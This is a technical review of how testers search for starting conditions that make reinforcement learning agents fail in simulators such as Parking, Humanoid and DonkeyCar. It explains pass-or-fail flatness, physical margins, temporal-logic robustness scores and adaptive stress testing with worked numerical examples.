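# Surrogate objectives for finding inputs that make reinforcement learning policies fail

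## What is tested and what counts as a failure

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The software acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to actions. Policies are now mostly neural networks. Researchers also call the trained policy an agent, and this report uses both words.

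A well-trained agent may park a simulated car from thousands of starting positions but crash from a handful of others, which developers want to find before deployment. Testing random starting positions is slow when failures are rare and every test requires a simulator run, so testers use search algorithms instead. A pass or fail result gives these algorithms little guidance, so researchers replace it with a surrogate objective, a graded score that estimates how close a test comes to failing. To define closeness to failure, they must first define what a test is and what counts as failing it.

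### One parking task

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, test an agent that parks a car in a 20-slot car park in the HighwayEnv simulator. Each test input, called a configuration, is 24 numbers: one for the goal slot, one for the car's heading, two for its position, and 20 zeros and ones that mark which slots are full. In their example, the car is at the centre, at position (0.0, 0.0), with a heading of 0.0 on a scale where 1.0 is a full turn. The goal is slot 20, and other cars occupy slots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13.

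An episode is one run of the agent from a configuration. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the simulator's state, and outputs an action, here a throttle setting and a steering angle. The simulator then moves the car and returns a reward. In Parking, the reward at every step is a penalty proportional to the car's distance from the goal, with a fixed bonus for reaching the slot and a large fixed penalty for hitting a parked car. The sum of an episode's rewards is its return, which training is meant to increase. The episode ends when the car is in the right slot with the right heading, hits another car, or runs out of time.

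The tester controls only the configuration. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) forbids any change after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic.

### Failure as a yes-or-no condition

A failure condition takes a finished episode and returns one of two answers. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function. Run policy $\pi$ from test $x$, record the trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and apply a testing criterion $TC$ to the record:

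$$O(x,\pi) = TC(\mathrm{exec}(x,\pi)) \in \{0,1\}$$

where 1 means failure. In Parking the answer is 1 if the car collides or has not parked by the time limit.

The tester chooses what counts as a failure, so failure counts from two papers are comparable only if they use the same condition. For example, Biagiola and Tonella count running out of time as a failure in Parking but as a success for a walking robot, because the robot's task is to stay upright until the end. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) count a car in the driving simulator CARLA as crashed if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps, so some of the cars they count as crashed may only have been slow.

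A low return does not always mean that the agent did something unsafe. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a functional fault, where the agent reaches an unsafe state, from a reward fault, where the return falls below a threshold. A driverless car that ignores stop signs has a functional fault but may earn a higher return because it arrives sooner. In the paper's running example, a car on a highway gains a point for each step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below. A car that drives at 25 the whole way hits nothing but gets a very low return. A search for low returns would find this slow car and could miss a dangerous one. How often the two faults coincide depends on the design of the reward. In Parking they coincide fairly well because collisions carry a large penalty, though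 a car that times out just short of its slot could still end with a better return than one that starts far away and parks after a long manoeuvre.

An agent is not at fault for failing a test that no policy could pass, such as parking in a slot that another car already occupies. Betten and colleagues call a test solvable if some policy can pass it, and they point out that an unsolvable test gives no information about the policy's quality. Kang and colleagues warn that invalid tests like these also inflate the failure count.

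Biagiola and Tonella deal with this through validity constraints. In Parking, the goal slot must be empty, the slot numbers must lie between 1 and 20, and the starting position must stay within 10 units of the centre in one direction and 5 in the other, which leaves room to manoeuvre. They intend every valid configuration to be solvable, but this is a designer's judgement that the constraints do not prove. A configuration is proven solvable if any policy passes it, which is why later work runs a second policy as a check. If every available policy fails, the test may be impossible or just very hard.

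Researchers disagree about which tests are hard and which are impossible. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to climb out. Kang and colleagues fix the car's initial velocity to avoid what they regard as an invalid test, a start at the valley bottom with zero velocity. Lin and colleagues recommend roughly the same test, a start in the middle with no velocity, as a way to make failure more likely.

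Other tests leave the starting conditions alone and tamper with the agent's observations. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lands a spaceship. A search over configurations might start the ship unusually high with little fuel. An adversarial test feeds the agent a false altitude reading, so that it fires its thrusters too late and crashes. The second kind of test measures robustness to corrupted sensors. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that such attacks lead to unrealistic states and leave open whether the agent meets its requirements when its sensors work. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) sets a related limit on its search, which may choose the worst starting condition it can find, but only from the distribution on which the agent trained. Everything that follows concerns starting conditions.

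### When the same test fails only sometimes

So far a configuration either fails or doesn't. With a random simulator or a random policy, the same configuration can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Uesato and colleagues write the outcome as $c(x,Z)$, where $x$ is the configuration and $Z$ collects every source of randomness in the agent and the environment, none of which the tester can observe or control. Each configuration then has a failure probability

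$$f_*(x) = \mathbb{P}(c(x,Z)=1)$$

and the agent's overall failure rate is the average of $f_*$ over configurations drawn at random from a stated distribution. An agent with a failure rate of 1% might fail every time on one configuration in a hundred, or one time in a hundred on all of them. A search can exploit the first pattern and can do nothing with the second.

Betten and colleagues define a test as a starting state plus the key that seeds the simulator's random numbers, and the policy always takes its most likely action, so the outcome repeats exactly. Biagiola and Tonella run each configuration ten times in their two non-deterministic simulators and count a failure only if more than half the runs fail. A configuration on which the agent fails 30% of the time has less than a 5% chance of six or more failures in ten, so their rule nearly always counts it as a pass. A tester who runs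 it once has a 30% chance of recording a failure. For a real car, most people would not count a 30% chance of leaving the road as a pass.

### Three test beds

The Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar environments recur in this research. In Parking, the layout of the car park and the car's starting pose vary. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) includes a more crowded example than the one above, with ten parked cars and a start at (1.83, −4.96), almost on the edge of the permitted area.

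Humanoid runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent drives 17 joints of a two-legged robot and has to keep it walking for 300 steps. The configuration is the robot's initial physical state: 24 numbers for joint positions and rotations and 23 for velocities, 47 in all. Each may differ from a reference pose by at most 0.03, so the whole test space is a small box of slightly different ways to stand. The episode fails if the height of the robot's abdomen leaves the range from 1 to 2, which means that it has fallen. Validity here is simply membership of the box, and nothing in that definition checks that a robot could recover from every pose inside it. (Uesato and colleagues also have a task called Humanoid, but theirs uses a body with 21 degrees of freedom that only has to stand.)

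In DonkeyCar, which Biagiola and Tonella call Driving, the agent steers a car from camera images. The configuration is the track, described by 12 pairs of a command and a value, or 24 numbers in total. A command can add straight road, add a left curve, add a right curve, or set the angle by which each unit of a curve turns. For example, setting the angle to 15.2 degrees and then adding a left curve of three units produces a bend of 45.6 degrees. A valid track starts and ends straight, never crosses itself, and has at least three curves, including one of at least 120 degrees and none over 170 degrees. The episode fails if the car leaves the road before the finish line.

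In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took logs of episodes from while agents for these three tasks were training, and reran most of the configurations with the finished agents.

| Test bed | Logged episodes | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate on re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5,099 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 12,000 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,779 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

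The rates don't show how many individual configurations changed outcome. In Parking, 71 went from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail, which is roughly what one would expect if the agent kept improving after its mistakes were logged. In Humanoid, 439 went from fail to pass and 406 from pass to fail. Improvement can't explain those 406 new failures. Many are probably due to chance, though the agent may also have become worse at some starting poses.

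### Four ways to search

Random testing draws configurations from the environment's generator, runs the agent on each, and records which ones make it fail, without using a score. At a failure rate of 1.4%, finding one failure takes about 70 runs on average. Very reliable agents require many more runs. Uesato and colleagues note that confidence that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$ requires at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes.

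Ranking also draws configurations at random, but it draws far more than it will run, scores them all, and runs only the highest-ranked. Xu and colleagues rank a pool of 3,000 and run the top 50 in the simulator. This makes sense only when scoring a configuration takes much less computing time than running it.

Hill climbing starts from one configuration and makes a set of slightly altered copies, its neighbours. It scores them, moves to the best, and repeats until nothing improves or time runs out. The starting point can be random or a failure seed, a configuration on which the agent failed during training. The trained agent may have learned to handle the seed, but a small change can bring the failure back. Biagiola and Tonella give the example of a Parking layout with a car beside the goal slot, where the agent failed in training but now passes. If the starting heading changes from 0.0 to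 0.5, so that the agent's car faces away from the goal, the agent may no longer manage the turn. When the score comes from a neural network, the search can also compute which parameter affects the score most and change that one instead of picking one at random.

A genetic algorithm works on a population of configurations. It selects high-scoring parents, swaps parts between them (crossover), makes random changes to the offspring (mutation), and keeps the best for the next round. For example, one Parking layout might have goal slot 20, heading 0.0 and six parked cars, and another goal slot 15, heading 0.5 and cars in slots 1, 3 and 9. If the algorithm swaps everything after the first parameter, one child has goal slot 20, heading 0.5 and the second parent's three cars. If the first parent's goal were slot 3, that child would have a car parked in its goal, and the algorithm would discard the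 swap as invalid. Because a population covers several regions of the test space, a genetic algorithm is less likely than a hill climber to get stuck on a configuration that scores higher than its neighbours but not highest overall.

All four methods propose a configuration, score it, run the agent on it, and check whether the agent fails, except that random testing skips the scoring. Hill climbing and the genetic algorithm may repeat the first two steps thousands of times before a single run, up to 5,000 times in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. This saves simulator time only if the score doesn't come from the simulator. If the score is the smallest gap between the car and its neighbours during the episode, the agent has to drive the episode first, so every candidate needs a run. In both cases the score only guides the choice of what to try, so a test is a pass if the agent parks the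 car, even if the configuration's predicted failure probability was 0.99.

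## Why pass-or-fail results give a search little to follow

The simplest score is the test result itself, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Failures are rare, so nearly every run scores 0. Every pass also gets the same score, whether a car cleared its neighbour by a metre or a centimetre, so the score gives no basis for preferring one passing test to another. These two problems have different remedies, and a method can address either one alone.

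### Rarity

If a share $p$ of configurations fail and a tester draws them at random, the first failure takes $1/p$ runs on average, and the chance that $n$ runs contain no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The finished Parking agent fails on 1.4% of configurations, and Xu and colleagues allow each testing method 50 simulator runs. Random testing therefore has a $0.986^{50}$, or about 49%, chance of missing every failure. The expected number of failures is 0.7, close to the 0.5 new ones that random testing found per 50 runs in their experiments. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 213 runs.

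A tester who stops after the average of $1/p$ runs still has a 37% chance of having seen no failure. A 95% chance of seeing one takes about $3/p$ runs. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. To be 95% confident that its car has less than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident. Their simulated humanoid, after 300,000 episodes of training, fails about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it at random for another 300,000 episodes would still leave about a 6.5% chance of finding no failure.

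Information theory also shows how little information each run provides. A fair coin toss provides one bit, and an event of probability $q$ provides $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. At a failure rate of 1.4%, a failure provides 6.2 bits and a pass provides 0.02. Averaged over all runs, that is about 0.11 bits per run. Fifty Parking runs therefore provide about as much information as five coin tosses, which isn't much for a search over 24 numbers.

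These calculations depend on the failure rate of the configurations that the tester draws. In DonkeyCar, 12.8% of the logged tracks fail on re-running, which predicts about six failures in 50 random runs. Xu and colleagues found fewer than one new failure on average, perhaps because the logged tracks were harder than those in their random tests.

### Flatness

More computers or a faster simulator would make the rarity of failures less of a problem, but all passing tests would still score the same.

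Suppose a hill climber starts from a Parking layout that the agent passes, and makes ten altered copies. Most likely the agent passes all ten too, so they get the same score as the original. McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, calls such a region a plateau. The climber stops there because none of the copies scores better than the original. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps moving, but its steps are small, so it keeps testing layouts much like the ones that have just passed. Random testing avoids this by picking each layout afresh.

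A genetic algorithm has a similar problem because it needs differences in fitness to select parents. In roulette-wheel selection, a common scheme, each configuration's chance of being selected is proportional to its fitness. McMinn points out that when the fitness values are close together, these chances are nearly equal and the search stagnates. The usual remedy is to select by rank, which gives the best configuration the same advantage however small its lead. Ranking can't help with exact ties, though, because the order of tied configurations is arbitrary. With a population of 50 random Parking layouts, about half of all searches would start with every fitness value at zero.

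Starting from a failure seed helps only partly. If the agent still fails on the seed, the seed already has the highest possible score, so the search can't improve on it and may keep finding slight variations of the same crash.

The flatness of pass-or-fail results matters only because failures are rare. If half of all layouts failed, a tester picking layouts at random would find a failure in two runs on average and wouldn't need a search.

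### The flag problem in ordinary software

Software testers had the same problem decades before anyone tested reinforcement learning agents. Suppose a line of code runs only if three whole-number inputs are equal. McMinn calculates that random inputs between 1 and 100 will reach it once in 10,000 tests on average. A yes-or-no result is the same whether a test misses by one or by ninety.

Webb Miller and David Spooner addressed this problem in a 1976 paper by replacing each condition in the program with a number that estimates how close the condition is to holding. For example, the condition $a = b$ becomes $|a-b|$, which the search tries to reduce to zero.

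In 1990 Korel applied the idea to the original program as it runs, and the number became known as the branch distance. In McMinn's worked example, the search needs inputs that make $b$ greater than $c$, and it starts with $b = 20$ and $c = 30$. The branch distance is $c - b$, which is 10 at the start. The search changes one input at a time. Changing a third input, $a$, has no effect on the distance, so the search leaves it alone. Raising $b$ reduces the distance, so the search keeps raising it until $b$ reaches 31 and the condition holds. A yes-or-no result would have been the same for every value of $b$ from 20 to 30.

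The method fails when the program stores the result of a comparison in a flag, a variable that can only be true or false. Suppose the target line runs only if $d = 0$. If the program tests $d$ directly, the distance is $|d|$, and the search can shrink it. If the program first sets a flag based on whether $d = 0$ and later tests the flag, the score is the same for every nonzero $d$ and drops only at $d = 0$. McMinn writes that evolutionary search then does no better than random search. Harman and colleagues proposed automatically rewriting such programs so that the later test uses the original comparison instead of the flag.

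The result of an episode is a pass-or-fail flag. In a driving simulation, the simulator computes the distance between the car and its neighbours at every step, but the tester's failure condition records only whether they touched. A surrogate objective can recover this lost information by using the distance.

The parallel is limited because the rewriting technique couldn't yet handle flags in loops, and an episode is a loop of up to hundreds of steps, with a neural network choosing the action at each one. Another technique in McMinn's survey applies better to episodes. When a loop gives the program several chances to meet a condition, Tracey computes the branch distance on every pass and keeps the smallest. Finding the smallest gap between a car and an obstacle over a whole episode is the same kind of calculation.

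Buehler and Wegener had already tested an early automated parking system with a search that varied the parking space and the car's starting position to minimise the smallest distance between the car and the area where it would collide. McMinn reports more than 25 collisions in about 900 simulated scenarios. He gives no failure rate for random scenarios, so the count doesn't show how much minimising the distance helped. Imprecise position calculations in the simulator had caused some of the collisions, so the search also exposed a fault in the test equipment.

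### An example with one parameter

A hypothetical example illustrates the benefit of a graded score. The test has a single parameter $x$ between 0 and 1, such as the car's starting position along a lane, and the agent fails when $x$ lies between 0.73 and 0.74, which is 1% of the range. Random testing needs 100 runs on average to find a failure.

Now suppose the simulator also reports a margin,

$$m(x) = |x - 0.735| - 0.005$$

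and the agent fails when the margin is zero or less. The margin has a single minimum, which allows golden-section search. This method tests two points inside the range, at about 0.38 and 0.62, and compares them. If the right-hand point has the smaller margin, the minimum can't lie to the left of the left-hand point, so the search discards that part of the range. The spacing is such that one of the two points is already in the right place for the next comparison, so each further step costs only one run and cuts the remaining range to 62% of its length.

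| Run | $x$ | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.348 | pass |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.112 | pass |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.024 | pass |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.114 | pass |
| 5 | 0.708 | 0.022 | pass |
| 6 | 0.674 | 0.056 | pass |
| 7 | 0.729 | 0.001 | pass |
| 8 | 0.743 | 0.003 | pass |
| 9 | 0.721 | 0.009 | pass |
| 10 | 0.735 | −0.005 | fail |

The tenth run fails. In general, about 11 runs are enough, because they shrink the range to $0.618^{10}$, or 0.8%, of its original width, which is narrower than the failure zone. Random testing has only a 10% chance of finding the failure in ten runs. With pass-or-fail results, golden-section search couldn't make even its first choice of which side to keep, because runs 1 and 2 both pass.

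(A tester could also sweep the range in 100 even steps, which would take about 50 runs on average. That works for one parameter. Ten values for each of Humanoid's 47 parameters would make $10^{47}$ tests.)

Golden-section search relies on there being only one minimum. Suppose that from around $x = 0.35$ the agent's route takes it close to a parked car, which it always clears. The margin now has a harmless dip as well:

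$$m(x) = \min(|x - 0.735| - 0.005,\ |x - 0.35| + 0.05)$$

The first run, at 0.382, has a margin of 0.082, and the second, at 0.618, has a margin of 0.112. The first margin is smaller, so the search looks for the minimum below 0.618 and discards the rest of the range, which contains the only failures. It then closes in on 0.35, where the margin is 0.05 and the agent passes every time. Searching with this misleading score is therefore worse than random testing, which still finds a failure after 100 runs on average.

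McMinn mentions a common repair, which is to restart the search from several places. In this example a hill climber that starts anywhere above 0.515 goes down into the failure zone, and that is 48.5% of the range. If each descent takes ten runs, restarting at random finds the failure after about 20 runs on average. More generally, if a descent costs $d$ runs and a share $b$ of starting points lead to a failure, the search takes about $d/b$ runs, and it beats random testing only if

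$$b > d \times p$$

If 1% of tests fail and each descent takes ten runs, a guided search beats random testing only when the slopes that lead to failure cover more than a tenth of the test space. If they covered only 5%, the guided search would take 200 runs, twice as many as random testing. This is one way random testing can match or beat a guided search, as it does in some experiments.

### What a surrogate objective has to do

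The example suggests that a surrogate objective should vary among passing tests, order them by how close they are to failure, and require little enough computation to be worthwhile. An objective can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

A score can have many possible values and still be the same for every passing episode. In Humanoid, the number of steps before a fall distinguishes between failures, since one robot may fall at step 20 and another at step 250. But every pass scores exactly 300, the time limit, and Xu and colleagues report that 93% of episodes reach it. In Parking, the length of a passing episode does vary, and Biagiola and Tonella use it as a sign of how much difficulty the agent had. For Humanoid, they measure how close the robot's abdomen came to the edge of its permitted height range.

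Ranking random candidates doesn't require graded scores, however. A predictor that returned only "pass" or "fail" would work well, as long as it was fast and always right. A pool of 3,000 random Parking layouts contains about 42 failures, and the predictor would pick them out. A hill climber couldn't use the same predictor, because small changes to a layout would usually leave the result unchanged. In a deterministic simulator, the true failure probability of any configuration is either 0 or 1, so a learned failure probability can guide a hill climber only because the model is imperfect and returns values in between.

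A score can also vary smoothly and still lead the search away from its target. In McMinn's example, the target line runs only if $r = 0$, and the program sets $r$ to 0 if $d = 0$ and to $1/d$ otherwise. The branch distance falls as $d$ grows, so the search moves $d$ from 1 to 40 to 4,000, away from 0, the only value that makes the line run. The length of a Parking episode could mislead a search less severely, since a car that starts far from its slot takes longer to park but is no more likely to crash.

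"Close to failure" can mean that the car comes physically close to an obstacle or that a small change to the configuration would produce a failure. A search needs the second kind of closeness, but a physical margin measures the first and is only a guide to the second. At the harmless dip in the one-parameter example, $x = 0.35$, the car comes close to an obstacle, but no small change to the starting position would make it crash.

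A surrogate doesn't have to order every input correctly to be useful. Biagiola and Tonella argue that a search needs only a direction. About three in four of the held-out configurations that their Parking classifier labelled as failures were not failures. It also caught only 17% of the real failures, but they still used it to guide the search.

In a random simulator, the true failure probability varies among tests that usually pass, so it would be an excellent guide. Uesato and colleagues show that a tester who knew it could do no better than to run the configuration with the highest failure probability repeatedly until it fails. But measuring it takes too many runs. To tell a configuration that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, with ordinary statistical confidence, a tester would need over 2,000 runs of each, and could find plenty of failures in that many runs.

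The failure score need not be a calibrated probability. If it were calibrated, 30% of the configurations with a score of 0.3 would fail. Ranking and hill climbing use only the order of the scores, so squaring every score between 0 and 1 would not change their results. Xu and colleagues deliberately train their model on a higher proportion of failures than the log contains, which distorts the scores, and they use only the order. Roulette-wheel selection is an exception because it picks each configuration with probability proportional to its score. A configuration with a score of 0.002 is twice as likely to be picked as one with 0.001, while configurations with scores of 0.901 and 0.902 are almost equally likely to be picked.

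### Grading outcomes and avoiding simulator runs

Researchers use the word "surrogate" for two things. A surrogate objective grades outcomes, while a surrogate model predicts them in place of the simulator, without running the agent. Many recent designs use both, which makes them easy to confuse, but a design can use either alone.

| Design | Grades passing tests | Avoids simulator runs |
|---|---|---|
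| Random testing with pass-or-fail results | no | no |
| Smallest gap measured in a real episode | yes | no |
| Learned model that predicts only "pass" or "fail" | no | yes |
| Learned model that predicts a failure probability | yes | yes |

Buehler and Wegener's parking tests gave every scenario a graded score but had to simulate each one. Ruderman and colleagues likewise changed mazes step by step and ran the agent on each new maze to see how well it performed. Biagiola and Tonella object that this requires a prohibitive amount of computation in environments more complex than mazes. Xu and colleagues use ten models together to score a configuration in about 10 milliseconds, so 5,000 candidates take about 50 seconds. Simulating the same candidates at 20 seconds each would take about 28 hours.

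A model that returns only "pass" or "fail" might find the most similar configuration in the training log and repeat its result. This would take almost no compute and could screen a large random pool, but it would leave a hill climber on the same plateau as before. A model can, however, learn to produce a graded score without graded data. Biagiola and Tonella's classifier learns only from pass-or-fail labels, but it outputs a number between 0 and 1 that varies among passing configurations.

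The rarity of failures is still a problem when the search avoids simulator runs, because the model has to learn from failures already found. For an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, collecting 100 failures for training would take about 11 million episodes. Uesato and colleagues address this by learning from weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often.

Margins measured in real episodes and margins predicted by a model can both lead a search into a harmless dip, but a predicted margin can also be wrong about the episode itself. With an accurate model of the margin in the first version of the one-parameter example, golden-section search would need only one simulator run, to confirm the failure at 0.735. If the model put the minimum at 0.75 instead, that run would pass.

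## Physical margins as distance to failure

A margin is a measured quantity that shrinks as an episode approaches its failure condition. In DonkeyCar, an obvious margin is the distance between the car and the road edge. The tester computes it at every step and keeps the smallest value:

$$m = \min_t d(t)$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance at step $t$, which is positive while the car is on the road and negative once it has left.

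Suppose the agent drives three tracks, and on each one the car can drift 2.0 metres from the centre before it leaves the road.

| Track | Largest distance from the centre | Smallest distance to the edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 m | 0.9 m | pass |
| B | 1.8 m | 0.2 m | pass |
| C | 2.1 m | −0.1 m | fail |

The pass-or-fail results separate only track C from the others. The margins also show that the agent came much closer to failing on track B than on track A, so a search that hasn't yet found track C would do better to alter track B rather than track A.

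In Parking, the margin can be the smallest gap to a parked car. In Humanoid, the abdomen's height $h$ must stay between 1 and 2, so the margin at each step is the distance to the nearer limit, $\min(h-1,\ 2-h)$. At a height of 1.1, the margin is 0.1. Biagiola and Tonella train one of their surrogate models, a regressor, on margins like these.

### From a requirement to a number

Many requirements have several parts, such as avoiding collisions and parking in time. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed a general method for turning such a requirement into one number. They write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how something changes over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Evaluating a statement normally gives true or false, but their rules give a score:

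| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| $d > 0$ at time $t$ | $d(t)$ |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A over time |
| eventually A | the largest score of A over time |

The score of "always $d > 0$" is therefore the minimum of $d$ over time, which is the road margin above. An episode satisfies the requirement if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this property soundness.

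Suppose a car in Parking never comes within 0.4 metres of another car, and it stops 0.1 metres from the centre of its slot, where the tolerance is 0.3 metres. The collision part scores 0.4, the parking part scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the whole episode scores 0.2. A car that hits nothing but never gets within 2 metres of its slot scores 0.3 − 2 = −1.7.

The score measures how much disturbance the episode could have tolerated. Fainekos and Pappas illustrate this with two signals and the requirement that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals meet the requirement, but one meets it so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail. They define a signal's robustness degree as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite result. On track B, any path that stays within 20 centimetres of the one the car drove also stays on the road.

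The rules in the table can underestimate this distance. The statement "$x \le 1$ or $x \ge -1$" is true for every number, so no disturbance can make it false, but at $x = 0$ the rules give both halves, and therefore the whole statement, a score of 1. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the rules never overestimate the distance.

The guarantee is about trajectories, but a tester changes configurations, so the tester also has to know how much a change in the configuration alters the trajectory. Suppose a run has a margin of 20 centimetres, and moving the car's starting position by up to 10 centimetres never shifts its path by more than 15. Then every start within those 10 centimetres also passes. Testers rarely know such a bound for a neural network policy. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that trajectories which stay close together have similar scores, provided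 that the distances in the requirement change at a limited rate. But one extra parked car might make the agent take a different route, and then the trajectory and its score can both change abruptly.

A simulator also records positions only at intervals, so a car could cross the road edge and return between two records. Fainekos and Pappas rule this out by limiting how much the distance to the edge can change between records. If that distance changes by at most 1 metre per second and the simulator records it every 0.1 seconds, the distance can fall at most 5 centimetres below the lower of two neighbouring records. If the smallest recorded margin is 20 centimetres, the car therefore stayed on the road, but if it is 3 centimetres, the car might have crossed the edge.

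Researchers use these scores in falsification, the search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. The search minimises the score and succeeds when the score falls below zero. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of S-TaLiRo, a tool that uses general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a form of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. Falsification can find a violation in a large system, but it generally can't prove that none exists.

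### Searching for likely failures

The failure with the lowest score may be one that would almost never happen. Another driver can nearly always cause a crash by swerving at the last moment, for instance. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the most likely failure. In their method, adaptive stress testing, an adversary chooses disturbances at each step, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and receives a reward:

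$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the miss distance, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the likelihood of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so among runs that fail, the most likely sequence of disturbances has the highest total reward. Among runs that pass, the adversary can use the miss distance to prefer one over another. Searching over disturbances during the episode is broader than searching over starting conditions, but the miss distance serves the same purpose in both.

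Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. ACAS X is not a reinforcement learning agent, and only the adversary learns here. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The miss distance was the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. They drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar data. For each encounter, they fixed the starting positions and let the adversary control how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

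The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up sequences of choices and gives more runs to those that have scored well. It found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters, using 2,000 simulated runs for each. That is about 11,000 runs per encounter with a failure, although the search used many of them to look for a likelier failure after finding the first. In a similar test with three aircraft and 1,000 runs per encounter, it found near collisions in 25 of 100. Lee and colleagues also ran random simulations of two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time as the tree search and found no near collisions.

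This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the miss distance, because the tree search also had other advantages over random simulation. Lee and colleagues say that a suitable miss distance can greatly speed up the search, but they don't report a run without it. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) describe an earlier ACAS X study as using an infinite penalty for every safe run and no distance. If that description is right, a search can find these failures even when all safe runs score the same.

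The reward also adds a distance to a logarithm, so the relative weight of the two terms depends on the unit of distance. One of the near collisions had a likelihood of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, so with a failure bonus of zero it would score its log-likelihood, about −40. A safe encounter with a log-likelihood of −20 and a miss distance of 150 feet would score lower, at −170, if distance is measured in feet. In kilometres, the miss distance is only about 0.05, so the safe encounter would score about −20 and rank above the failure. Koren and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a large constant from every run that ends without a failure.

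They also apply the method to a reinforcement learning policy, a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart while the adversary pushes the cart. They describe the set-up but don't give failure counts. They compute the miss distance from the final state alone, so a pole that almost fell halfway through and then recovered counts as no closer to failure than one that stayed upright throughout. Using the minimum distance over the whole episode would capture the near fall.

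### When one requirement hides another

The pole-balancing policy fails if the cart moves too far from its starting point or the pole tips too far. Suppose the limits are 2.4 metres and 12 degrees, and in one run the cart reaches 1.8 metres and the pole reaches 11 degrees. The margins are 0.6 metres and 1 degree. The combined score is the smaller number, 0.6, so it reflects only the cart and masks how close the pole came to its limit. If the angle is measured in radians instead, the pole's margin is 0.017, and the score for the same run reflects only the pole.

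Koren and colleagues use a normalised distance. One way to normalise is to divide each margin by its limit, which gives 0.25 for the cart and 0.08 for the pole, whatever the units. But this assumes that a tenth of one limit matters as much as a tenth of the other.

The aircraft example shows how much this assumption matters. An encounter is safe if at every moment the aircraft are at least 100 feet apart vertically or at least 500 feet apart horizontally. Under the temporal-logic rules, the score at each moment is the larger of the two margins. Compare three encounters at their closest moment:

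| Separation, vertical and horizontal | Straight-line distance | Larger margin, in feet | Larger margin, as a share of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 ft and 0 ft (safe) | 120 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 50 ft and 550 ft (safe) | 552 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 50 ft and 450 ft (failure) | 453 | −50 | −0.1 |

Margins in feet make the aircraft that pass directly above each other look closer to failure than the safe pair 550 feet apart, and rescaling the margins reverses the order. Neither order is right in general, because the correct one depends on whether the aircraft can more easily lose 20 feet of vertical separation or 50 feet of horizontal separation. The straight-line distance that Lee and colleagues used has a worse problem, because it makes a safe encounter at 120 feet look more dangerous than a failure at 453 feet.

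Rescaling also leaves some of the masking. If the cart drifts from 1.8 to 2.1 metres while the pole still reaches 11 degrees, the smaller normalised margin remains 0.08, so the score does not reflect the cart moving closer to its limit. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* proposes scores based on averages as an alternative to the usual ones. However, a plain average over time could hide a failure, because a car that briefly leaves the road but stays in the middle for the rest of the lap would have an average margin well above zero.

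Another remedy is to keep a separate score for each requirement. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) do this in SAMOTA, a method described in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*. They tested Pylot, a driving system made up of several neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. Pylot had to meet six requirements: follow the lane, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid static objects, obey traffic rules, and reach its destination in time. SAMOTA treats the degree to which each requirement is violated as a separate objective until the search finds a scenario that crosses that requirement's threshold. A scenario in which the car almost hits a pedestrian therefore stays in the search even if the car keeps perfectly to its lane.

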